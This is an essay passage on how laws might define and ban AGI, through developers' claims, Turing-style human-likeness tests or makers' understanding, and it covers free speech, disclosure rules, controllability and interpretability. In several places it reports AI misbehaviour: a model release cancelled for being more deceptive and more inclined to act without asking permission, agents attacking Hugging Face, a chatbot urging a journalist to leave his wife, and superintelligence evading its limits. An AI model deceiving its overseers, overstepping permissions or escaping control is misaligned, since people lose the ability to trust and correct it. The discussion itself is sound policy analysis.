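So a company of OpenAI's size would find it difficult to run a secret AGI programme, but it might not need one. It could reach AGI by improving an office assistant one release at a time, and every internal document could truthfully describe a better office assistant. A whistleblower would have no AGI plan to expose. This is the accidental route that Aguirre described with GPT-4, and a test of aims can't cover it.

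A ban based on what developers say they are building would also punish candour. Much of what the public knows about the risks comes from executives who said openly what they were trying to build and what could go wrong. If prosecutors could use those statements as evidence, company lawyers would stop executives from making them, and outsiders would learn less about how far the work had progressed. A government could respond by making companies report what their systems can do, but that requirement would have to cover companies that had never mentioned AGI.

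### Boasts, contracts and GPT-6 Astra

Other companies say "AGI" when they have nothing like it. Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* reports that Altman called GPT-5 "generally intelligent" and a "significant step along the path to AGI" before its release in 2025. Futurism regarded this as Elon Musk-style salesmanship. A law against claiming to build AGI would mostly affect the companies that boast most, and would miss developers that keep quiet about their work.

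If the offence is trying to build AGI, however, a developer who falsely boasted of doing so could argue that he never tried. He would then have to admit in court that he had misled his customers and investors, who might sue him. Executives would presumably boast less under such a law, which would leave prosecutors with fewer claims to use as evidence.

OpenAI and Microsoft spent several years trying to attach legal consequences to the term "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempt through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" through Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Willison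 thinks is not concrete enough for a contract. In a 2023 agreement the companies instead used a test of $100 billion in profit, roughly the maximum due to OpenAI's earliest investors. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned this arrangement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both report that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI's announcement gives simplicity and predictability as reasons and doesn't mention any trouble with the definition. Still, two rich companies with good lawyers had tried measuring AGI by profit and then referring the question to experts, and they came to prefer a contract that doesn't depend on AGI.

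The panel was in effect a private claims test that also checked the developer's claim. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft needed protection against a premature declaration. Under a criminal ban, companies would have the opposite incentive, so none would declare AGI and a panel that waited for a declaration would never meet.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, declaring AGI no longer affected Microsoft's rights. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). "I think we're there," he said (The Next Web, 2026), though it isn't clear that he was speaking for the company. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, while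 a contributor to Entrepreneur wrote that OpenAI had stopped short of saying so (*AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*). Three days after the launch, an OpenAI executive was reported as saying that the company was 80% of the way to AGI and that he or she expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year (TMTPost, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology press). Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that it was "sort of" here (Information Age, *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*).

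Outsiders disagreed as well. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, announced that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. She said that the charter's definition depends on what a society chooses to pay for, and that the other, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or at what they must be outperformed. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress in Astra but did not claim that it was AGI.

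A court would struggle to decide from this whether Astra is AGI, but it would have little trouble deciding whether OpenAI had been pursuing AGI. An executive who says the company has reached AGI and one who says it is 80% of the way there are both saying that AGI was the goal. The dispute is therefore a much bigger problem for a ban on finished AGI than for a ban on pursuing it. A company that believed it had already reached AGI could argue that it was no longer pursuing it, so a statute would need to name superintelligence too. Altman says people at OpenAI now mostly talk about superintelligence anyway.

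### Free speech

In the United States, a claims test would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Whether it complies would depend largely on whether the law punishes a statement or uses it as evidence of something else.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a case about a racist assault. In 1989 Todd Mitchell, who was black, pointed out a white boy to his companions and urged them to "go get him". They beat the boy, leaving him in a coma for four days. The maximum sentence for the battery was normally two years, but Wisconsin raised it to seven because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race, and the trial judge gave him four. Mitchell argued that the extra time punished his opinions, and Wisconsin's highest court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It said that the ordinance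 it had ruled against a year earlier, in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*, was directed at speech, while Wisconsin's law was directed at violence. The justices added that prosecutors may use a defendant's earlier statements to prove motive, intent or the elements of a crime.

On this reasoning, Congress probably could not make it a crime to say "we are building AGI", but if building AGI were a crime, prosecutors could use OpenAI's charter as evidence. The offence TsviBT describes, paying someone with a prohibited job description, falls between these cases because it punishes an act, the payment, on the basis of how the job is worded. A government could defend it by arguing that courts have long allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) makes this point about hazardous AI capabilities.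 But for this defence to succeed, the work in the job description would already have to be illegal.

Mitchell's case gives only limited support to a ban. Beating someone unconscious is a crime whatever the motive, and Mitchell's motive only lengthened his sentence. Training an AI model is legal, and under a ban the developer's aim would make it a crime. Intent can also turn taking a coat into theft, but people may have a constitutional right to write and discuss software, and they have no such right to take coats. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read them and exchange ideas through them. They think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the set of numbers that training produces, because these only give instructions to a machine.

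If courts did extend protection to AI development, Mark and Scher warn, an outright moratorium could come close to a "prior restraint", an order that stops speech in advance. American courts almost never allow these. The government has to show that the speech would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, so he is unlikely to be inventing obstacles to a ban. He and Mark wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential as governments had demonstrated the bomb's. The attack on Hugging Face has since given governments some evidence to cite in court, though it was far less destructive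 than a nuclear explosion.

A ban could also discourage people from speaking. Mitchell's supporters feared that people would suppress their bigoted opinions in case a prosecutor later used them, but the Court found this too speculative, since it would matter only to someone who went on to commit a serious crime. A researcher who discusses general intelligence every working day would have much more reason to worry. TsviBT's argument depends on that worry, because he expects the ban to work mainly by discouraging people. Much research consists of writing and talking, so the effect he hopes for is partly one that American courts try to prevent.

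Legal scholars disagree about how much of AI the First Amendment covers. Salib and colleagues, defending a California safety bill, argue that such laws restrict model weights because of what the weights do. They say weights hardly ever express anyone's ideas, because no human writes them or can read them. They point out that a state can forbid outdoor fires in a dry year, even if this temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees, arguing that a company's choices about training data, alignment goals and guardrails are editorial decisions like a publisher's. The courts have not resolved the question. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech was "not prepared" to hold that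 it was, and the case ended in a settlement.

Even if Salib and colleagues are right, their defence is a poor fit for a claims test. If two companies trained identical models and only one called its model a step towards AGI, a claims test would stop only that company, whereas a ban on outdoor fires applies to everyone.

A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by defining the forbidden activity without reference to developers' claims and using those claims only as evidence. The Sanders–Casar bill takes roughly this approach, defining superintelligence by what a system can do. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), so prosecutors could sometimes convict a developer without proving what it was aiming to build.

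### The test applied to the four cases

A ban on pursuing AGI would most easily cover GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has said since 2018 that it aims to build AGI. The ban would apply to Astra and its successors whether or not they are AGIs themselves. A ban on writing an AGI might not cover Astra, because prosecutors would have to prove that it is one.

The ban wouldn't apply to the retailer with the customer-service chatbot, because it isn't trying to build AGI. If it rents the underlying model from OpenAI, the ban would apply to OpenAI, and the retailer might have to find another supplier. A rule based only on wording could still cause problems. In September 2026, Donald Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil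 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A software company that copied the government's term in its brochures could then fall under the ban for describing an ordinary refund service as superintelligent.

Whether a ban based on developers' stated aims would cover AlphaFold depends on whether it applies to companies or to projects. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, so a ban that applied to whole companies would cover AlphaFold, which campaigners want to keep. A ban that applied to individual projects would exempt AlphaFold, but a company could divide its AGI work into a memory project, a planning project and so on, each with a modest description. Investigators would then have to look at where the results ended up. The chemical and biological weapons treaties also restrict by purpose, but they apply that test to substances an inspector can find and weigh.

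The secret start-up has made no public claims, so a test of public statements would miss it. Conspiracy law would fit it well, because a dozen people have agreed to build AGI and have rented computers to do it. But the police would need a reason to investigate a scheduling company, and because only a dozen people know the secret, it might be a long time before one of them reveals it.

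## Banning systems that can pass as human

A ban based on a human-likeness test would cover any system that people can mistake for a human being, regardless of what its developers claim. A company couldn't avoid the ban by not disclosing its aims, because an examiner would only have to talk to the system. The idea for the test comes from the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think.

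### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to pass as her. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that Turing's well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about how well machines would play by around 2000, and are not part of this criterion. In most modern versions, usually called Turing tests, the interrogator tries to tell which of two correspondents is human.

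Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the most careful version of the Turing test so far, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some AI models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

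| AI system | Students | Online workers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was playing against.

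Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, thought that time limits as short as five minutes might explain results like these. When Temtsin ran the game on GPT-4 without a time limit, the model fooled only one participant. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 more 15-minute games with 205 online workers, using LLaMA again and the newer GPT-5. They report that three systems reached at least 50% when suitably prompted. Only two had done so in the short games, so the third must be GPT-5.

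Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and held the games in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a model trained on relatively little of it. They preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. In 36 games, some lasting more than an hour, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' real accuracy could be anywhere from about one third to two thirds. But it was clearly far from what Temtsin found with GPT-4, so the improvement in models probably matters more than the time limit.

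### What passing shows

Passing the Turing test shows that a model can imitate a person in conversation, which is a weaker conclusion than Turing's question suggests. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, which follows simple rules, but without a persona it did no better. GPT-4.5 without a persona didn't do significantly better than ELIZA either. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without making it more intelligent.

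Interrogators mostly judged style. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked a witness as human because it had made a mistake, and Jones and Bergen note that a modern model has to pretend not to know things most people don't know. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones lists "fallibility" among the human traits a well-prompted model can show. A superintelligence that answered every question as well as it could would therefore quickly fail the test.

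The result also depends on the judges. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on language, especially slang and colloquial forms, were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, which depends on how well members can spot an outsider. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

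The test can still be useful to lawmakers. Jones and Bergen describe it as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and whether it can deceive people about what it is. A government might want to restrict such machines, even if they aren't intelligent, for two quite different reasons.

### Hoel and the human-animal hybrid

In June 2021 the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel published the essay *We Need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*. The title refers to the revolt in the *Dune* novels after which humanity forbids machines that resemble the human mind. Hoel thought that arguments about consequences could not justify a ban, because anyone can answer a story about extinction with an equally good story about hospitals and endless leisure. He wanted people to treat general AI the way they treat human-animal hybrids, as something wrong to create even if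 useful.

His rule would require a company, before making an AI, to show that the system "can't pass certain general tests", that it is specialised in some fundamental way, and that it isn't conscious in the way people are. The rule is broader than a Turing test because an examiner could use any test of general ability, including one that involves no conversation.

The condition about consciousness is odd given Hoel's later essay, *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*. There he argues that intelligence can exist without consciousness, so future AI may be extremely intelligent but not conscious at all. He relies on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules in books. Hoel calls AIs without consciousness "abominations" because they would replace conscious beings with systems that experience nothing.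 A developer who proved that its general AI was not conscious would therefore meet one of the 2021 conditions, but would also have proved that it had built what the later essay condemns. To exclude such systems, the 2021 conditions must rely almost entirely on the requirement that a system be specialised.

How persuasive this is depends on whether the reader shares the sense of abomination. Many people feel it about human-animal hybrids, but the law on hybrids doesn't depend on how human the result seems. In Britain, licensed scientists may create embryos that mix human and animal material, but may not implant them or keep them for longer than 14 days. An inspector can check both limits without deciding what makes something human. Hoel's general tests have no comparable limit, and somebody would have to choose which tests count and what score is too high.

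The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021) replied to Hoel in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*. He agrees that people shouldn't create abominations but thinks that Hoel's rule can't work. He argues that the forbidden abilities may be inseparable from the ones the developer wants. The only way to find out whether an AI passes a test is to build and test it, and if it passes, somebody has to decide whether to destroy a being that may be conscious. Since nobody can test for consciousness, he says, the only sure method is to ban all AI research, which no government will do.

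The first point has held up, since people now find language models useful largely because they are general. The second is a problem for anyone who thinks a machine might be conscious, though regulators could reduce it by testing smaller versions during development. De Vries also argues that a ban would stop AI from saving lives. If self-driving cars prevented even 10% of road deaths, they would save about 135,000 people a year. But a system that only drives is specialised, so Hoel's rule would probably allow it. A benefit that only general AI could provide would have been a better example.

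He also argues that some good would come of the early failures, because without them the healthy conscious AIs of the future would never exist. To agree, the reader has to believe that beings who don't yet exist lose out if nobody creates them, and that creating them justifies suffering among the first generation. Someone who thinks that creating an abomination is wrong in itself won't accept that justification.

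### Dennett and counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to machines that pass as human, not to machines with minds. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) accuses companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* includes extracts in which he calls for governments to outlaw both creating counterfeit people and "passing along" counterfeit people, as they do with forged money.

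Dennett thought that counterfeit people, AI systems that can pass as human, would undermine trust between people, much as forged banknotes give everyone a reason to doubt real ones. He thought this would happen even if people learned reliable ways to expose the counterfeits. He also thought these systems threatened democracy, which depends on the consent of citizens who are informed and have not been manipulated. He added that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

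Jones and Bergen's results support the point about trust. Each time an interrogator picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they also judged a real person to be the machine. The interrogators were more suspicious than people usually are because they had been told that one of their two correspondents was an AI, but Dennett expected the same suspicion to spread outside the laboratory.

An imitation of a particular friend could do more damage than an imitation of a stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it impersonate the researcher to 20 friends and colleagues. Thirteen picked the real researcher, which is too few to rule out guessing. But the rules made the model harder to detect, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask what they had given each other for a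 birthday, as a suspicious friend could outside the experiment.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does. They asked what would be counterfeit about a chatbot that has beliefs in this sense. Another reader answered that Dennett never said that everything with beliefs is a person. This seems right, but Dennett's proposal doesn't depend on it, because a machine can have beliefs and still deceive someone about being human.

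Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Dennett's claim that counterfeit people are the most dangerous artifacts in history is hard to defend when nuclear weapons exist, but the case for a law against impersonation doesn't depend on it, just as the case for banning forged money doesn't depend on forgery being the greatest danger in the world.

### Disclosure laws

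Legislators have mostly responded by requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader, requiring developers to design systems to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video.

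China has had rules on human-like AI services since July 2026. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 covering systems that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users plainly that they were not talking to a person, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

These laws answer much of Dennett's objection, because a chatbot that announces itself isn't passing for a person and so isn't a counterfeit one. Dennett's own remedy was also a kind of disclosure. He proposed hidden watermarks, like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes, and wanted phones and computers to detect them and warn the user. He wanted harsher enforcement than any of these laws provides, including "horrific penalties" for disabling a watermark and liability for companies whose products others misuse. In *We URGENTLY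 need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that Dennett was right in 2023 and that the need for a national law in the United States has become urgent since.

Disclosure addresses only part of Dennett's worry. Someone who knows that a companion is a machine can still become attached to it and take its advice on how to vote. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice won't label it as fake, so the law can only punish him afterwards or make the tools harder to get. These are reasons to add rules about manipulation and fraud, but not to stop companies from building systems that could pass as human if somebody misused them.

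Hoel objects to the existence of the machine, so telling people that it is a machine wouldn't satisfy him. Labeling a human-animal hybrid likewise wouldn't satisfy critics who object to creating one. A government that accepts Dennett's argument can therefore allow general AI and regulate how companies present it, while a government that accepts Hoel's has to stop companies from building it.

### When everyone wants to fail

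Turing designed his game for a machine that tries to pass, but under a ban the developer would want it to fail, which is much easier. In 19% of Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogator asked whether the witness was human. A developer could train its system to answer that question truthfully, and the system would lose every one of those games while remaining just as capable. Many commercial chatbots already say they are AI when asked.

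A regulator could respond by testing whether a system can pass as human when someone tries to make it do so. This would extend the ban to almost every good language model, because the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's score was only a set of instructions. Writing one takes no special skill, since Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT write its own. But a rule that considered only how a product behaves when it is sold would allow almost everything.

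A ban on systems that can pass as human would have come too late, because Meta released LLaMA-3.1-405B's weights for anyone to download in 2024 and nobody can recall the copies. The ban would also apply to ordinary writing assistants and customer-service tools.

The rule would also need to specify the test precisely. LLaMA with a persona fooled online workers much more often than students, so a system might pass or fail depending on whom the regulator hired as interrogators. Under the usual standard, a system passes if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at spotting it, and in a small enough trial they almost never are. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 fooled the online workers at a rate not significantly below 50%. A regulator would have to run large trials to avoid banning systems that people can usually detect.

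It couldn't save money by using AI judges either, at least with the models available in early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversations, found that people classified them correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

A more serious problem is that a system can be dangerous without talking to a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly exchanged messages with one another. They did not need to sound human, and a Turing test would not have measured their ability to find security holes or coordinate an attack. Imitating people could help an agent trick an employee into giving it a password, so the test does measure one dangerous skill. But a law that relied on the test would encourage developers to build powerful agents that communicate badly, which would make those agents harder to supervise without making them safer.

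Hoel's version partly avoids this objection because his general tests could include programming or planning. But adding such tests makes the ban less about passing as human and more a limit on general ability, which raises the same problems of choosing and weighting tests as defining AGI does.

### What the test would do to the four examples

GPT-6 Astra could probably pass as human if someone gave it a suitable persona, since much weaker models have. Whether a ban covered it would depend on whether the law applied to any model that can be made to pass or only to models that normally do. Only the wider rule would give advocates of a ban the result they want, and it would also prohibit far less capable models. Hoel's rule would cover Astra whether or not it sounded human, because OpenAI could hardly show that it is specialised.

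The retailer's chatbot is the clearest violation, because customers already mistake it for a person, but it is also among the least dangerous of the four. Under a disclosure law, the retailer could comply by adding one sentence at the start of each conversation. A ban on anything that can pass as human would force the retailer to use a clumsier chatbot or hire more staff, even if every customer knew what they were talking to.

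Neither version of the ban would prohibit AlphaFold. It can't hold a conversation, and predicting protein structures is clearly specialised enough to meet Hoel's standard. This is an improvement on the claims test, which might have prohibited AlphaFold because of DeepMind's ambitions.

A start-up secretly trying to build artificial general intelligence has no system to test yet. Hoel would require it to prove its system harmless before building it, but a company hiding its purpose won't apply for permission. If it later built an agent that wrote software and never chatted, an examiner using a Turing test would find that the agent couldn't pass as human and would allow it.

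## Banning systems their makers do not understand

An understanding test would restrict any system whose makers can't explain or predict how it works, even an agent that never talks to people. Nobody who builds large neural networks can yet fully explain or predict how they work.

### Why the makers don't know

For most of AI's history, people designed systems part by part and could usually tell in advance whether a change would help. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, describes these older methods and compares them to aeronautics and nuclear engineering. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had by then become the dominant approach.

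A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. To train a language model, a computer feeds it some text, and the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The computer compares these probabilities with the word that really came next, works out how the error depends on each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

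$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. The version of ChatGPT that Russell discussed had 175 billion weights.

Developers write the training program and choose the text, but they don't write the behaviour that results. They can look up any weight, but they can't tell from its value what it is for. Russell called trained networks black boxes "because their internals are largely impossible to understand".

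Russell thought that makers might also not know what goals a model has. People write with goals, such as persuading someone or selling something, and a model that learns to imitate their writing may pick up similar goals. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 wrote pages telling a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, which a company can do without knowing why the chatbot behaved as it did or what else it might do.

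### Three meanings of "understand"

A law would have to specify the kind of understanding it required. Developers might have to explain which parts of the network produce a behaviour and how. They might instead have to predict, before training, what the finished model will do and be able to do, or guarantee limits, for example that the model will never copy itself onto other computers.

People can explain a system, predict its behavior or guarantee limits on it without being able to do the other two. Meteorologists can explain the physics of weather but can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. A zookeeper can't explain how a lion's brain works or predict where the lion will lie down, but can guarantee that it will stay in its enclosure while the gate is shut.

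### Proof before sale

Russell complained about the missing explanations, but he asked for limits on AI systems. In aviation, medicine and sandwich-making, he said, a provider has to show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. He wanted the same rule for AI, and if a provider couldn't show this and so couldn't sell its system, "so be it". His criteria included bans on systems copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Providers would also have to build in an effective way to shut down a system and all its copies. A system that broke the rules would have to leave the market.

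A developer could meet these criteria without explaining any of its network's weights. But it is hard to show that a network will never do something when nobody knows how it works, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Russell expected the rules to push companies into research on making AI predictable and controllable. This is an advantage over a claims test, which would lead companies to stop making the claims.

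Russell did not claim that his criteria would be enough. He told the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify their precursors. His criteria also applied mainly to systems on the market, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage during testing. He also suggested computer chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof of its safety that the chip could check, which would cover unreleased systems too. Programmers have shown that this works for some conventional software, but nobody can yet write such a proof for a large language model.

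### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

The AI researcher Alex Turner has proposed banning powerful models whose abilities their developers can't predict. A regulator could apply a rule like this by having the developer file forecasts of the model's abilities before training, then testing the finished model against those forecasts.

Developers can already forecast one thing quite well, which is how accurately a model will predict text. They usually report this as perplexity:

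$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and $N$ is the number of words. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI used much smaller training runs to closely forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text, but it didn't forecast the unplanned abilities that Aguirre pointed out. You can't tell from a perplexity score whether a model can find security holes.

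On 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a shared measure for deciding when a developer must show stronger safeguards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

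A model's behaviour seems at least as hard to forecast as its ability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, according to an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to make the new model less honest. It deserves credit for catching the problem in tests before release, but Turner's rule requires that knowledge before training.

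The rule also has some gaps. A developer could forecast a score "between 10% and 90%" and be right, so the regulator would have to decide how precise a forecast must be. The regulator would also have to list the abilities that matter, and the worst surprise might be an ability nobody had listed. Finally, a developer could pass the test with a dangerous model, for example by correctly forecasting that it will be able to break into banks' computer systems. Forecasts give a government time to block a model, but the government needs another rule for deciding which models to block.

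### Whether control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Russell or Turner and argues that no one can control a superintelligence. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, summarises Yampolskiy's 2022 paper in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. On Hunt's account, people can't explain how today's AI works or predict what it will do, and this will get worse as AI becomes more capable, so they won't be able to control it. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, the ban should be permanent.

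Yampolskiy's argument concludes that a system can't be controlled because it can't be explained or predicted, and this inference is doubtful. A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger chess program, because someone who could would play just as well. But the player can be confident that the program will make only legal moves, since a few lines of ordinary code enforce the rules. So it is possible to know a system's limits without knowing what it will do within them. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, would look for ways around its limits. This is a good reason to expect control to be difficult, but to show that it is impossible, he would need to show that every limit can be evaded.

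Mathematics doesn't seem to rule out a superintelligence that people can control. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. So no inspector could have a procedure that correctly sorted all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe. But engineers don't need to judge all possible programs. They can write one in a form that is easy to check, and they have proved important properties of real programs this way. The networks that companies train today are not in such a form, so Yampolskiy's argument, like Aguirre's, is strongest against present methods.

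Hunt also argues that any safety measure will only ever be probabilistic, and that a superintelligence will exploit the smallest hole. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be good enough. Leike is right that governments accept some risk from aircraft and power stations, but the risk from a superintelligence would recur for as long as it existed. If people had a 1% chance of permanently losing control each year, the chance over a century would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. So "good enough" would have to mean a very small annual risk, or one that keeps shrinking.

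Yampolskiy seems to think a controllable AI is very unlikely rather than impossible. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% has excellent reason to oppose building one. His argument supports a moratorium with a very demanding condition for lifting it, but doesn't establish that nobody could ever meet that condition.

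### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, can see more than they could when Russell testified. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a tool they built, the Jacobian lens, that lists the words a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them.

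A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every position in the text, roughly one position per word. The researchers measured how a small change to the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the list at the final layer, at the same position or any later position $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and over a thousand texts:

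$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read the model's internal state $h_\ell$, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's last step, which converts the result into scores for words. The highest-scoring words show what that state tends to make the model say. Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to mention something from how the model is using it in one text.

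When researchers asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens they used to examine the model showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other cases, the lens showed a model noticing a bug in some code or working out a protein's function from its raw sequence. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

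This is progress towards explanation, and developers could use it to catch a model that hides its intentions, but it is still far from a full account of how the model works. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures this part of the model only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, the lens reads only concepts that fit a single item in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part that the lens reads. When the researchers suppressed the part it does read, the model struggled with complex reasoning but could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences. Finding "trick" is therefore good evidence of a problem, but developers would have much weaker grounds for ruling one out if the word did not appear.

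### Reading the reasoning a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a simpler source of evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that its reasoning and actions let monitors detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

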